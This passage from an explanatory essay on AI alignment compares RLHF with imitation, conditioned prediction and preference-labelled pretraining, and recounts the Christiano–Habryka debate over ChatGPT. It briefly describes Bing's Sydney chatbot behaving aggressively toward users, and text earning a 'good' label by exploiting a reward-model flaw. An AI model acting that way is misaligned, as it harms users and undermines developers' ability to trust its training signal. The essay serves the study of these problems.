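An agent that has to stay close to the average could delete the project every time while diverging from the average by about 5 nats. If it has to stay close to the cautious imitator instead, no finite limit on divergence would allow this. In general, if the true explanation is among those the imitator keeps, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the real person would. A limit on divergence from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person. Designers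 can make it as likely as they want that the true explanation is kept by having the imitator keep more explanations, but the imitator then has to ask for help more often.

Requests for help become rarer over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at each step is finite. The probability could fall as slowly as $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ steps, for example, which would mean about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 in the first million.

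No one can yet build this imitator, because it would have to compare all possible explanations. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, since all the models might overlook the same possibility. They also accept that any such limit would make a superhuman system less capable. A known method could in theory make a KL limit preserve the demonstrator's safety, but no released language model uses it.

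### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

In January 2023 Christiano defended his early work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. One criticism was that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He answered that RLHF was not yet very important commercially and that imitation learning worked nearly as well. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

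Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He thought RLHF was about the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had the effect of roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credited most of that to RLHF. He also didn't think others would have done the same work soon anyway, because Anthropic, founded largely by former OpenAI staff, was the only other leading lab to build its own RLHF pipeline between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

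Christiano replied that the base model had improved a great deal since GPT-3, and that RLHF had made only a modest difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. He thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to users and had made it easy to try, and that most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained it only with supervised learning on good dialogues.

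Habryka and Christiano's disagreement about money was partly a misunderstanding. Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2% to 5% in that total. They still disagreed about how much later advanced AI would arrive if ChatGPT had not been released. Christiano estimated one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to sixteen.

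Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about what supervised training could do. Habryka thought good example dialogues would be very hard to produce and would give developers less control over details such as keeping a chatbot away from controversial remarks, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano thought those chatbots had failed mainly because the models behind them were much weaker.

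In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. The chatbot became known as Sydney and soon behaved aggressively towards users. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence for his side, since the result looked commercially unviable to him. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, though neither of those had been through RLHF. Another suggestion was that RLHF changes a model's good answers only modestly but has a larger effect on how often it gives bad ones. That would reconcile much of what both sides had seen, but nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

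Later evidence partly supports each of them. The answers from DeepSeek's R1 scored much higher for appeal after its last stage of training, which included preference rewards. But R1 was already a usable assistant before that stage, and we can't know whether the public would have cared about such a difference when ChatGPT launched.

If Christiano was right, OpenAI could have had much the same success with a model trained only to imitate people who write helpful answers. That model would no longer have represented the public at large, but it would have kept the protection Christiano described, because its training would never have rewarded it for finding something its demonstrators wouldn't do.

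This depends on who writes the good dialogues. If the model writes them and people only select the best, the training is technically supervised but close to reinforcement learning. On average, the first update on the selected answers points in the same direction as a reinforcement learning update that rewards each selected answer with 1 point and each rejected answer with none. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, some commenters therefore counted FeedME as a kind of reinforcement learning. Others objected that it doesn't assign credit over time and so doesn't train a model to aim for high reward. Hubinger and colleagues thought that training on answers chosen for their high reward was essentially the same as reinforcement learning. A single round of selection is still milder. Like conditioning on a high rating, it limits how much more likely any answer can become,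 while reinforcement learning can keep making the same answer more likely.

### Access to base models

In March 2023, a reader of *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reported that OpenAI was removing access to code-davinci-002, the base model behind the GPT-3.5 series, and would apparently not offer the GPT-4 base model through its API either. That left Meta's LLaMA, which had leaked online, as apparently the most powerful base model available to the public. Outsiders were losing the model they needed to compare base and tuned models just after Conjecture had published such a comparison.

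The shortage didn't last, and much of the later evidence about post-training comes from open base models such as Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. But outsiders still often see only the finished product for leading commercial systems such as Claude.

Today's open base models are also less pure imitators of people than the original GPT-3 was, if their developers trained them on web pages from after 2022. Someone who wanted to study a model that imitates only humans could restrict the training text to earlier years, but the model would then lack information about recent events.

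### Conditioning a predictor

Hubinger and colleagues proposed keeping powerful models as predictors and choosing carefully what they predict. They considered this the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work out of a language model. Developers would describe a situation in which capable people had produced the desired work and have the model predict what those people wrote, instead of training it to give good answers.

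Their examples show how hard it is to choose the right description. When they gave text-davinci-003 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that unfortunately there is no single solution, which is probably what a real article with that title would have said. They then added "ARC Technical Report" before the title (ARC is an alignment research group), and the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. The second text looks more like a serious attempt, but it doesn't show whether the model was predicting its best solution or just a report that claims to have one.

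Predicting the future caused similar trouble. They asked text-davinci-002 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic, and it often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. It might also reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. They suspected, without much confidence, that the model treats text from the future as fiction. They suggested marking all training text with its date and web address. Developers could then ask for a page from a particular website and year, and the model would be less likely to treat the page as a joke or a story.

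A critic of the proposal thought it would work only if models generalized exactly as the theory assumes. Developers can't easily tell what a model infers from a prompt, and if they try many prompts and keep those with the best results, they are again selecting for results without understanding the condition they have chosen. The critic also argued that getting less out of each model would force developers to wait for larger ones. If a well-trained GPT-6 could do some useful piece of safety research, a merely conditioned model might need to be as large as GPT-8 to do the same work, and would be more dangerous because it would be smarter. A defender answered that the larger models are coming anyway, so it is worth learning how to use them safely.

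The main developers did not replace post-training with conditioning. Researchers still use the main ideas behind conditioning to study what post-training does, including which character a chat model is predicting.

### Putting preferences into pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Tomasz Korbak and colleagues made the more modest proposal of using a reward model during pretraining. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to imitate everything in its data, including insults and faulty code that post-training then has to suppress. In the version of their method that worked best, a program scores each piece of text and puts a "good" or "bad" label in front of it. The model learns to predict both kinds of text, and developers later prompt it with the "good" label to get good text.

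In their experiments with small models, this reduced unwanted text by up to a factor of ten and did little harm to the models' other abilities. It also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same preferences. The model trains on log loss throughout and never receives a reward for its own answers, so it remains a predictor under a condition that its developers chose. Steiner had recommended the same kind of training for rated answers.

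Labels don't solve every problem with imitation. A text can get the "good" label by exploiting a flaw in the reward model, and an AI may have written it. The method is also inconvenient, which may be why it isn't widely used. Developers who change their minds about what counts as good have to relabel the data and repeat at least part of the most expensive stage of training, whereas they can apply RLHF to a model they already have.
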